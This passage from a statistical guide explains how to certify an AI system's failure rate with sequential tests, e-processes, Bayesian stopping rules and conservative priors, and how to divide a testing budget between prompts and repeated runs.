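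In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the system fails at least 1% of the time, so the bettor bets on clean trials. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, fair odds pay a profit of 1 unit for every 99 staked. Staking a fraction f of the bettor's capital therefore multiplies that capital by 1 + f/99 after a clean trial and by 1 − f after a failure.

With a stake of 80%, those factors are 1.0081 and 0.2. They are the same factors as in Wald's likelihood ratio for 0.2% against 1%, so the running score in the SPRT is the logarithm of this bettor's capital. If the true failure rate is p, the average factor per trial is

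(1 − p) · 0.998/0.99 + p · 0.2 = 1.00808 − 0.80808p.

| True failure rate | Average factor per trial |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0065 |
| 1% | 1.0000 |
| 2% | 0.9919 |
| 5% | 0.9677 |

The bet is fair at the limit and unfavourable at every higher rate, so a single bet tests all the unsafe rates at once.

An e-process is a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under every possibility the null hypothesis includes. A stopping time is a moment chosen by any rule that uses only the results so far. The bettor's capital is an e-process because no rule for when to stop betting can turn a fair or unfavourable game into a favourable one.

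### Why an unsafe system rarely makes the bettor rich

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. For an alpha of 5%, the threshold is 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

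To see why, imagine 1,000 bettors who each start with one unit, bet on a different unsafe system, and stop if they reach 20 units. None of their bets is favourable, so their expected total at any later date is at most 1,000 units. Those who reached 20 still hold at least 20 each, and nobody can hold less than zero, so the expected number who reached 20 is at most 50, or 5% of the bettors. This limit holds for any date, however distant, so it also applies to a test with no planned end.

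The evaluator passes the system when the capital reaches 20. With a stake of 80%, that happens at trial 373 if there are no failures, 574 if there is one, 775 if there are two and 976 if there are three. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that such a test is the SPRT without its lower boundary, so the evaluator decides when to give up on a system.

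The trials don't have to be independent, but the test is valid only if an unsafe system has at least a 1% chance of failing each trial, given everything that came before. Drawing a fresh case every time ensures this, but repeating cases may not. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of cases and always succeeds on the rest, and the evaluator runs each case 20 times in a row. Once the system succeeds on a case, its other 19 runs on that case are certain to succeed, so the bettor wins those bets without risk. The system's overall failure rate is 5%, yet it would pass at trial 373 about 38% of the time.

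*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) applies the same kind of test to the steps within a single agent run to flag runs that are likely to fail. This is a different problem from measuring how often the agent fails.

### Where the unused error goes

Ville's inequality gives only an upper limit, and a test may use much less than its 5%. In their simulation of 100 looks, Patra and Jha got only 2.2% false positives from an e-value procedure. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. For an unsafe system, the bettor's starting unit divides into four parts:

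1 = 20 · P(pass) + overshoot + losses + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which the capital exceeds 20 at a pass, counting runs that don't pass as zero. The losses are the amount the bettor expects to lose to unfavourable odds, which is zero when the failure rate equals the limit. The remainder is the average capital in runs that have not passed, counting runs that have passed as zero.

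In the running example, the four parts for a system at the limit with a budget of 1,000 trials are 0.895, 0.006, 0 and 0.099. Dividing the first by 20 gives a 4.5% chance of a false pass. For a likelihood ratio, de la Peña and colleagues also show that the remainder, here 0.099, equals the chance that a system at the target has not yet passed. The test therefore passes 90.1% of systems at the target within the budget and meets both error requirements.

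Overshoot matters more when each observation carries more evidence. One of their examples tests a success rate of 50% against 90% on up to 50 observations. Each success multiplies the capital by 1.8, so the capital often ends up well above the threshold of 20 when it crosses, and the false-positive rate is only 3.5%.

An evaluator who sets a maximum length in advance can use some of the spare error by lowering the threshold. In a test of 50% against 60% on up to 150 observations, de la Peña and colleagues lowered it from 20 to about 13.2. The false-positive rate rose from 2.95% to 4.99% and the power from 64% to 71%, but the guarantee no longer held beyond observation 150. The previous section's 963-trial test also uses a lower threshold that is valid only up to a maximum length. It is the 80% bet with a threshold of 18, and its chance of a false pass is 5.0% by trial 1,000 but would rise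 to about 5.5% if testing could continue indefinitely.

### How much to stake

A larger stake makes the capital grow faster on clean trials but loses more of it at each failure:

| Stake | Failure rate it suits best | Trial at which a clean record passes | Trial at which a record with one failure passes | Average trials to pass a 0.2% system, with no budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 820 |
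| 80% | 0.2% | 373 | 574 | 620 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 314 | 629 | 850 |
| 100% | 0% | 299 | never | some never pass |

If the bettor stakes all the capital on every trial, each trial without a failure multiplies it by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 when 0.99^n falls to 5%. The zero-failure test uses exactly this condition, so it is the most extreme bet available. One failure reduces the capital to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

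The best stake for a known failure rate is the one that maximises the average growth in the logarithm of the capital, because logarithms add up from trial to trial. For a target p1, it is 1 − p1/p0, which gives the likelihood ratio. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, use the growth rate g to plan the length of a test:

expected trials ≈ ln(1/alpha) / g.

For a good system and a stake of 80%, g equals the SPRT's average score change, 0.00481, so the formula gives 622 trials. A bet tuned to the wrong effect may have very little power.

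In the running example, a bettor who keeps staking 80% tends to lose money if the true failure rate is 0.6%, even though that rate is below the limit. The system would then pass only about half the time, however many trials the evaluator ran. With a stake of 40%, it would be certain to pass eventually, after about 3,200 trials on average.

### Betting without knowing the failure rate

One remedy is to split the starting unit among several bets. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process, provided the weights don't depend on the data. Suppose the evaluator puts half a unit on the 80% bet and half on the 50% bet, and passes the system when their combined value reaches 20. A system with no failures then passes at trial 429, instead of 373 with the 80% bet alone. In return, a system with a failure rate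 of 0.6% will eventually pass, because the 50% bet still grows at that failure rate.

The evaluator can also adjust the stake as results come in. Before each trial, they estimate the failure rate from the earlier trials and bet as if the estimate were correct. The stake may depend on anything that has already happened, but not on the result of the trial they are betting on. The observed rate is a poor estimate because if the first trial is clean, the rate is zero and the evaluator would stake everything on the next one. Ramdas and colleagues note that slightly smoothing the estimate often solves this problem.

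Suppose the evaluator behaves as if they had already seen one failure in 500 trials. After n trials with k failures, their estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 500), and they place no bet if it is above 1%. A system with no failures passes at trial 352, sooner than with the constant 80% stake, because the estimate falls as clean trials accumulate. But failures delay passing more than they do with the constant stake. The system passes at trial 620 with one failure and 847 with two, and it can't pass within the budget with three. Only 81% of good systems pass by trial 1,000, compared with 90% for the 80% stake.

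The loss from learning the rate can be far larger than this. In Koning and van Meer's example with 100 measurements, estimating the effect during the test reduced the sequential test's power from 79% to 47%. An evaluator with a definite target rate should normally bet on that rate.

Earlier results can also guide which cases to test next. Later sections discuss this for choosing evaluation items, as in *CELEUS* (2026), and for auditors searching for groups on which a system does badly.

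### Intervals that hold at every trial

Testing the failure rate against one limit doesn't show how low the rate might be. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain an interval by betting against every candidate failure rate m in a separate game, using the same trials for all of them. The evaluator rules out a candidate when the capital in its game reaches 20. The game against the true rate is fair, so its capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The rates not yet ruled out after each trial form an interval, and these intervals make up a *confidence sequence*. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate.

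If the evaluator bets on 0.2% in every game, the capital against m after n trials with k failures is

(0.002/m)^k · (0.998/(1 − m))^(n − k).

After 1,000 trials with two failures, this is at least 20 for every m above 0.77%, so the upper end of the interval is 0.77%. The exact bound for a fixed-size test of 1,000 trials is 0.63%.

A bet on 0.2% can never rule out 0.2% itself, so it works better for a verdict than for an estimate. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) gives a formula that needs no target. It spreads the capital over all possible rates, with extra weight near 0 and 1:

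B(k + ½, n − k + ½) / [B(½, ½) · m^k · (1 − m)^(n − k)],

where B is the beta function. The upper ends compare as follows:

| Trials | Failures | Fixed-size exact bound | Sequence betting on 0.2% | Sequence with no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 1.19% | 2.12% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.95% | 1.14% | 1.91% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | 0.77% | 1.23% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.43% |

The sequence with no target starts badly because it in effect bets on an initial estimate of 50%. In the game against 1%, it loses almost half its capital on the first clean trial, and it takes 680 trials without a failure to bring the upper end below 1%. The sequence is also wider partly because it gives a useful lower end, which the fixed-size bound in the table lacks.

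The gap narrows as trials accumulate. With the default bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend, the interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), while a fixed-size interval shrinks with √(1/n). The logarithm appears because the interval must be valid at every trial, and it grows very slowly.

Since the 5% guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the evaluator may keep the lowest upper limit reached so far. A system that passes at trial 373 and fails at trial 374 therefore keeps its pass under that guarantee. The later failure is still evidence, so the certificate should report it.

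### What the freedom costs

In the running example, most of the cost comes from stopping early at all or from not having a target. Very little comes from the freedom to ignore the plan:

| Test | What the evaluator must fix beforehand | False passes at the limit by trial 1,000 | Good systems passed by trial 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at trial 1,000 | Number of trials, failures allowed | 2.9% | 94.8% |
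| 963-trial test | Passing points, maximum length | 5.0% | 90.6% |
| 80% stake, threshold of 20 | Stake | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Adaptive stake, threshold of 20 | Rule for setting the stake | 3.9% | 81.3% |

The 80% stake passes good systems half a percentage point less often than the 963-trial test. If the evaluator gives up at the fourth failure, it takes an average of 540 trials on a good system instead of 523.

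Published comparisons are often much less favourable. Holmes and Walker report that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed-size test. In their example with normally distributed measurements, the fixed-size test had 90% power and a representative e-process had 44%. Their method, which predicts the fixed-size test's result, reached 91% with a maximum sample about 2% larger. Unlike the e-process, it is limited to that maximum.

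Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a clinical trial with two treatment groups and 20 equally spaced looks. A group-sequential design had 86.1% power and the e-process had 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had more power, so the comparison depends on how often the evaluator looks as well as on the bet. The loss in the running example is small partly because the bet matches the target exactly, overshoot is negligible, and the single look at trial 1,000 leaves much of its permitted error unused.

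Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group-sequential designs when the looks are fixed in advance and power matters most, and e-processes when unplanned looks or extensions are likely. Applied to certification, this advice makes the 963-trial test slightly better if 1,000 trials is a firm maximum. If anyone might extend the budget after seeing the results, the threshold of 20 is better, even though it adds 13 trials to each passing point.

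An evaluator can stop at any time but still has to count earlier losses. Suppose an evaluator loses most of the first unit, starts again with a new one, and repeats this until the tenth attempt reaches 20. The evaluator has now staked 10 units in total. Ramdas and colleagues show that averaging e-values is valid, and if the first nine attempts ended with almost nothing, the average is about 2, far too low to pass.

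### Changing the plan partway

Clinical statisticians have long used *adaptive designs*, which let them use the results of a trial's first stage to choose the size of the second. Beforehand, they must fix a *conditional error function*, which sets the error rate permitted in the second stage for each possible first-stage result. This rate must average no more than alpha if the null hypothesis is true.

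Brannath and Fischer show that these designs and tests based on e-values are formally equivalent. The conditional error is alpha times the bettor's capital, up to a maximum of 1. With an alpha of 5%, a capital of 5 permits an error rate of 25% in whatever testing follows. Koning and van Meer's method from the previous section, which reuses a test's current value as a new error rate, follows the same principle.

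Suppose a system has had four failures in 1,000 trials. The 963-trial test would have ended without a pass at the fourth failure. Under the 80% bet, the capital is 4.8, and the evaluator may ask for more trials. If they keep the same stake and see no more failures, the system passes at trial 1,177. They could instead stake everything from trial 1,001 onwards, which is equivalent to treating the capital as a conditional error of 24% and running a zero-failure test at that level. The system would then pass after 142 more trials without a failure. A different team could run those trials, even if it joined only because the early results looked promising.

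The two fields differ mainly in their aims. Adaptive designs aim to use all of the permitted error, and Brannath and Fischer show that they can often improve on tests based on e-values because of this. E-values leave some error unused so that the evaluator can continue later. They also let the evaluator choose alpha after seeing the data, but the guarantee then applies to an average loss, not the chance of a false pass. An evaluator who has promised at most 5% false passes should still fix alpha before the first trial.

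## Does a Bayesian evaluator need to correct for early stopping?

A Bayesian evaluator can calculate the probability that a system is safe without knowing why testing stopped. But if the evaluator has also promised to pass systems at the failure limit at most 5% of the time, early stopping still matters, because how often those systems pass depends on the rule for stopping.

### Why the stopping rule drops out

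Bayesian statistics describes an unknown failure rate with a probability distribution. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, which gives how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. To get the *posterior*, they multiply the prior at each rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescale so that the total probability is 1.

At a failure rate of p, a particular sequence of n trials with k failures has probability p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). The evaluator decides whether to stop from the results alone, so the decision adds no factor that depends on p. An evaluator who planned 298 trials and one who stopped at 298 because the record looked good therefore reach the same posterior if they have the same prior and results.

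The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. If there are no failures, the probability that the rate is below 1% is

1 − 0.99^(n + 1),

which first exceeds 95% after 298 trials. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use beta distributions for individual prompts, for example to estimate how often a model refuses each harmful request.

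The posterior reaches 95% after 472 trials with one failure, 627 with two, 772 with three and 912 with four. Each count is one less than the size of the fixed-size test that allows the same number of failures.

Suppose the evaluator updates the posterior after every trial and passes the system as soon as the probability that its failure rate is below the limit reaches 95%. This is almost the same rule as extending a fixed-size test after each failure, which gave a system at the limit a 9.3% chance of passing by trial 628. Under the Bayesian rule, that chance is 9.4% by trial 627 and 11.9% by trial 1,000.

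### How both sides can be right

If 100,000 systems had failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as the uniform prior assumes, about 1,000 of them would be below the 1% limit. If the evaluator gave each system up to 1,000 trials and stopped as soon as the posterior probability of a failure rate below 1% reached 95%, about 638 systems would pass. About 32 of those, or 5%, would have failure rates of 1% or more, as the posterior implied.

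Those 32 come from 99,000 bad systems, most of which fail too often to come close to passing. The 11.9% applies only to systems right at the limit, which are rare in this population. But if every developer submitted a system with a failure rate of exactly 1%, 11.9% would pass and all of those certificates would be wrong. The Bayesian calculation averages over the prior, while the frequentist one gives the procedure's error rate at a fixed true failure rate. Patra and Jha therefore list coherence given the prior and control of false alarms as separate guarantees.

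The Bayesian guarantee is thus only as good as the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested this by repeating simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued that it is not a problem. Rouder drew each true effect from the prior and collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. The stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. When De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect at one plausible value, the stated odds were slightly inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much more inaccurate with optional stopping.

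De Heide and Grünwald conclude that an evaluator who truly believes the prior can stop at will, but that most Bayesians in practice use default priors chosen for convenience. They test belief by asking whether someone would bet on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for success rates, makes a rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as likely as one between 49% and 51%. They asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet on those terms, and most refused. Jeffreys' prior also changes with the stopping rule, so an evaluator who uses it has to know the rule.

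The uniform prior is no better for certification, because it gives a 50% probability that the system fails more than half the time, and few developers would submit such a system. The choice of default prior also matters a great deal when failures are rare. With Jeffreys' prior, a run without failures reaches a 95% posterior probability that the system meets the limit after about 190 trials, instead of 298 with the uniform prior. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 15% chance of completing those 190 trials without a failure.

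### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

A Bayesian evaluator can still meet a limit on false passes by requiring a higher posterior probability, and 98% is enough in the running example. If the evaluator checks after every trial, the system passes at trial 389 with no failures, 580 with one, 748 with two and 905 with three. The trial-by-trial calculation used for the 963-trial test shows that a system whose failure rate is at the limit passes 4.6% of the time and a good system 91.2%, so the rule meets both requirements. If the evaluator stops testing at the fourth failure, the rule takes about 545 trials on average for a good system, compared with 523 for the 963-trial test. The 4.6% figure holds only if testing ends by trial 1,000.

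Drug regulators also want to know the error rates of Bayesian designs. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration released in January 2026. The agency expects sponsors to state their success criteria, justify their priors, and work out beforehand how the design would perform. Sponsors can calibrate some designs to traditional error rates.

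If the budget might grow, the evaluator can use a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio in which either likelihood can be averaged over a range of failure rates. De Heide and Grünwald point out that when the null hypothesis is a single fixed rate, a Bayes factor controls false positives under any stopping rule. It is then an e-process, like the bettor's capital in the previous section. Suppose the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly 1% and the alternative spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1%. If the evaluator passes the system when the Bayes factor reaches 20, a system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. A system with no failures passes at trial 449. This is 151 trials later than under the 95% posterior rule, but the 5% limit holds however long testing continues.

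### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Some evaluators want to estimate how well a model performs, not test whether it meets a limit. *Optstop*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, does this and ends the evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two stopping rules. The main rule ends the evaluation when the *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with a stated posterior probability, is narrow enough. The default probability is 97%, and the validation tests required a width below 5 percentage points. The other rule ends the evaluation when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

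The interval comes from a hierarchical model in which each test item has its own success rate. The model assumes that these rates follow a normal distribution on a log-odds scale, and it estimates the distribution's mean and spread from the data. The estimate for an item with few runs therefore also relies on results from the other items. The tool can stop repeating a single item or stop testing the whole group.

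Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Nearly all had 200 items, each run ten times. Every evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 59% to 84% when answers were scored only as right or wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

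Errors of that size hardly matter for a score of 50% or 80%. In the running example, though, an error of 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, is three times the failure rate of a good system. A precise estimate also doesn't limit the chance of a false pass. With a uniform prior, 68 trials without a failure give a 97% interval narrower than 5 points, and a system with a 1% failure rate completes 68 trials without a failure about half the time.

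*Optimal stopping*, AISI's announcement of the tool, acknowledges that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%, four times the true rate, but with it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. This result supports using the safeguard but not its default threshold, because the experiment turned it on below 10% instead of 1%. If the tool applies the default threshold to an estimate like 2.7%, the safeguard will stay off when it is needed.

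An evaluator who uses optstop for rare failures must record a failure as 1 and a success as 0, because the safeguard acts only on low scores. The model also keeps each item's rate above about 0.25%, so it can't return a good system's rate of 0.2%. In simulations with moderate differences between items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Even with the safeguard on, the tool can stop before establishing whether the failure rate is below the limit. With a uniform prior, 12 failures in 1,600 trials give an interval from roughly 0.4% to 1.3%, which is narrow enough to stop but includes the limit.

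### After a failure and a repair

Engineers normally have to fix any fault that testing reveals in safety-critical software, which changes the system being evaluated. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the reactor must shut down. With a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

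The regulator proposed that if the software failed, its makers should repair it and repeat the original test. This seemed conservative because it gave no credit for successes before the failure. Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure. Software that fails on its tenth demand is probably unreliable, so the next test should be harder.

Their first rule keeps all the results and continues until the posterior again reaches 99%, which takes 6,635 demands in total with one failure and 8,402 with two. An early failure makes the next test longer than the original, but a late one makes it shorter. They prefer a rule based on prediction. A 99% probability that the failure rate is below the limit leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, without saying how much higher. They therefore require a high probability that the software will handle some number of future demands without failing.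 For about 99% confidence in the next 46 demands, the first test is again 4,602 demands, but any failure makes the next one longer:

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands, limit on the failure rate | Further clean demands, prediction for the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The prediction rule also does better by the frequentist standard. Suppose the repairs change nothing and the software fails on exactly one demand in 1,000. With three attempts at the original test, it would have a 3% chance of passing. Under the rule based on the failure rate, its chance of passing reaches about 2% by the point where the rule allows two failures. Under the prediction rule, its total chance of passing is about 1.05%, however many failures and repairs follow, because the extra demands required after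 each failure make later passes very unlikely.

Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault because its share of the failures is unknown and may be tiny. They admit the assumption is not conservative enough, because a bad repair could make the software much worse.

### Starting from a partial belief

Most evaluators cannot justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend a single statement about the system, based on its design or earlier tests. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable posterior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

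Suppose the evaluator has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below the 0.2% target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that for a clean record the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the limit. After n clean trials, the posterior probability that the system is below the limit is at least

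θ · 0.998^n / [θ · 0.998^n + (1 − θ) · 0.99^n].

The number of trials needed for 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.2% | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system at the limit gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93 | 39% |
| 50% | 366 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 639 | 0.2% |

The method is conservative about everything the evaluator did not specify, but it uses the stated belief as given. If the prior confidence is 90%, most of the assurance comes from that belief, so the evaluator needs good evidence for it.

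Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. A single death can remove the advantage of a strong prior. In an example with a stricter limit, one death raised the requirement to 3.88 billion miles for an assessor with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million for the classical test. The stated belief is compatible with an almost perfect car, which would hardly ever have caused that death, so under the worst prior the death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

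They also address a problem that Littlewood and Wright left open, which is that a new version might be worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, and the assessor's only initial evidence that it meets the safety goal is the comparison with the old version, for which there was direct evidence.

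All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if the evaluator slightly doubts this. In their nuclear example, the evaluator assigns a 5% probability to the results being positively correlated. As trials without failures accumulate, the evaluator's confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

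A simplified version shows why. Suppose the evaluator initially gives a 90% probability to a good system with a 0.2% failure rate and independent trials, 5% to a system with a failure rate at the 1% limit and independent trials, and 5% to a system that also has a 1% failure rate but produces the same result on every trial of a given test. This third system has a 99% chance of completing a test of any length without a failure, while the good system has only a 14% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. The probability that the system is good therefore rises to 92% after about 140 trials without a failure, then falls to 71% after 1,000.

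The drop depends on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that trials are independent for good systems but perfectly correlated for some bad ones. In practice, though, a very long clean record can be a warning. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or that the grader may be missing failures. In a follow-up paper, they extend the method to records that contain failures and find that such a record can occasionally justify more confidence than a clean one. An isolated failure at least shows that results can vary within a test and that the grader can detect a failure.

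## How should a budget be divided among prompts, repeats and hazards?

A budget of 1,000 trials could cover one run on each of 1,000 prompts, ten runs on each of 100 prompts, or 100 runs for each of ten kinds of harm. Most of the error rates given so far are based on the assumption that every trial uses a new prompt. Repeated runs on one prompt tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than runs on new prompts would.

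### Prompts against repeats

The result of a trial depends on both the prompt and the run. Let V_b be the variance of the failure rate between prompts, and V_w the average variance between runs on the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two. For M prompts run K times each,

Var(p̂) = (V_b + V_w/K) / M.

Repeats shrink only the second term of the variance. If the total number of trials T = M · K is fixed, the variance equals (K · V_b + V_w)/T, which is smallest when K is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which compares models by the probabilities they assign to texts, also finds that one response per prompt is best for its estimates.

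The loss from repeating prompts depends on the correlation ρ between two runs on the same prompt, which is V_b divided by the total variance p(1 − p). The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) · ρ.

With 100 prompts run ten times each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 trials give about as much information as 270 independent ones. At a failure rate of 1%, this correlation means a prompt that has just failed has a 31% chance of failing on its next run.

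| Runs per prompt | Design effect | Independent trials that 1,000 are worth | Chance that a system at the 1% limit gets through 300 trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 769 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 16% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 27% |

The last column assumes that failure rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution. An evaluator who ran 30 prompts ten times each and treated the results as 300 independent trials would pass a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit more than five times as often as intended.

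Miller's results suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is realistic. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the correlation between translations of the same problem multiplied the standard error by 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. These figures are for accuracy on ordinary questions, and the correlation between rare failures could be quite different.

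*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions on the same subject accounted for 72% of the variance in the score. Using the calls for more questions and wordings, instead of asking each question three times, roughly halved the error. At the two smallest budgets, the nominal 95% intervals from the three-repeat design contained the true score only 91% and 93% of the time.

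Repeats are still useful when new prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing a prompt costs c and running it costs r, the variance for a given total cost is smallest when the number of runs per prompt is about

K = √[(c/r) · (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a prompt costs ten times as much to write as to run, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.3, each prompt should get about five runs. Repeats also help find prompts that fail only occasionally.

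Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variation between runs usually exceeded the variation due to the choice of questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation in difficulty. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A certificate concerns only one system, so there is no second score to cancel the differences between prompts.

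### What counts as one trial

The design effect also applies when similar prompts are each run once. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that many safety tests use prompts generated from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to illustrate the problem. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and found four cases in which its response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt. The card doesn't report how many of these 1,640 responses were harmful.

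The choice of denominator could reverse a verdict. For four failures in 328 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.8%, which exceeds a 1% limit. An evaluator who counted the same four as failures in 1,640 trials would get a bound of 0.56% and pass the model, but this calculation counts prompts in the numerator and responses in the denominator. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was worse than the refusal, the number of harmful responses was between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the samples, so at least some of the failures were correlated.

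In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next prompt. Kaur counts the whole attack as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial must start again with a different attacker or random seed and no information from the first. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact denominator. None of the disclosures described the correlation between trials.

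Kaur advises against dividing the number of trials by the design effect and using the result in the exact binomial bound, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the probability of a particular count. For 30 prompts run ten times each, the division gives 81 effective trials, and a system at the limit would complete 81 independent trials without a failure 44% of the time. The beta model in the table puts the probability of no failures at 27%. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal counts alongside one from a model that includes the correlation.

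A simpler remedy, which needs no estimate of the correlation, is to treat each prompt as one trial and count it as a failure if any of its runs fails. A system at the 1% limit then has at least a 1% chance of failing a randomly drawn prompt, so 299 prompts without a failure are enough however strongly the repeats are correlated. But each repeat is another chance to fail, so this rule rejects good systems more often than running each prompt once, which also uses less of the budget.

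### Repeats in a sequential test

Checking after every trial is unsafe if consecutive trials share a prompt. In the earlier e-process example, with 20 runs of each case, a system with a 5% failure rate passed 38% of the time. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, avoids this by making the cluster the unit of data, which here would be all the runs on one prompt. The method updates the evidence only when a cluster is complete, and it allows any correlation within the cluster.

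Lindon's exact tests assume normally distributed outcomes, and the more general version needs many clusters. Neither suits failure counts near zero. The bettor from the section on e-processes can follow the same principle by placing one bet per prompt on the share of its runs that fail. With a stake of 80%, ten clean runs of a prompt multiply the capital by 1.0081, the same as one clean run would. One failure in ten runs multiplies it by 0.93, compared with 0.2 if the prompt is run only once and fails.

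This test is valid whatever the correlation, but even with no failures it needs 373 prompts, or 3,730 trials at ten runs each. If the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.3 and the beta model from the table, a likelihood ratio test can pass a system with no failures after 87 prompts, or 870 trials. That saving depends on both assumptions being right. With one run per prompt, 373 trials with no failures are enough without either assumption.

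The prompts also need to come in random order. If the easy ones come first, a sequential test may pass the system before it reaches any hard ones. Pilditch recommends shuffling for the same reason when using optstop.

### Several hazards

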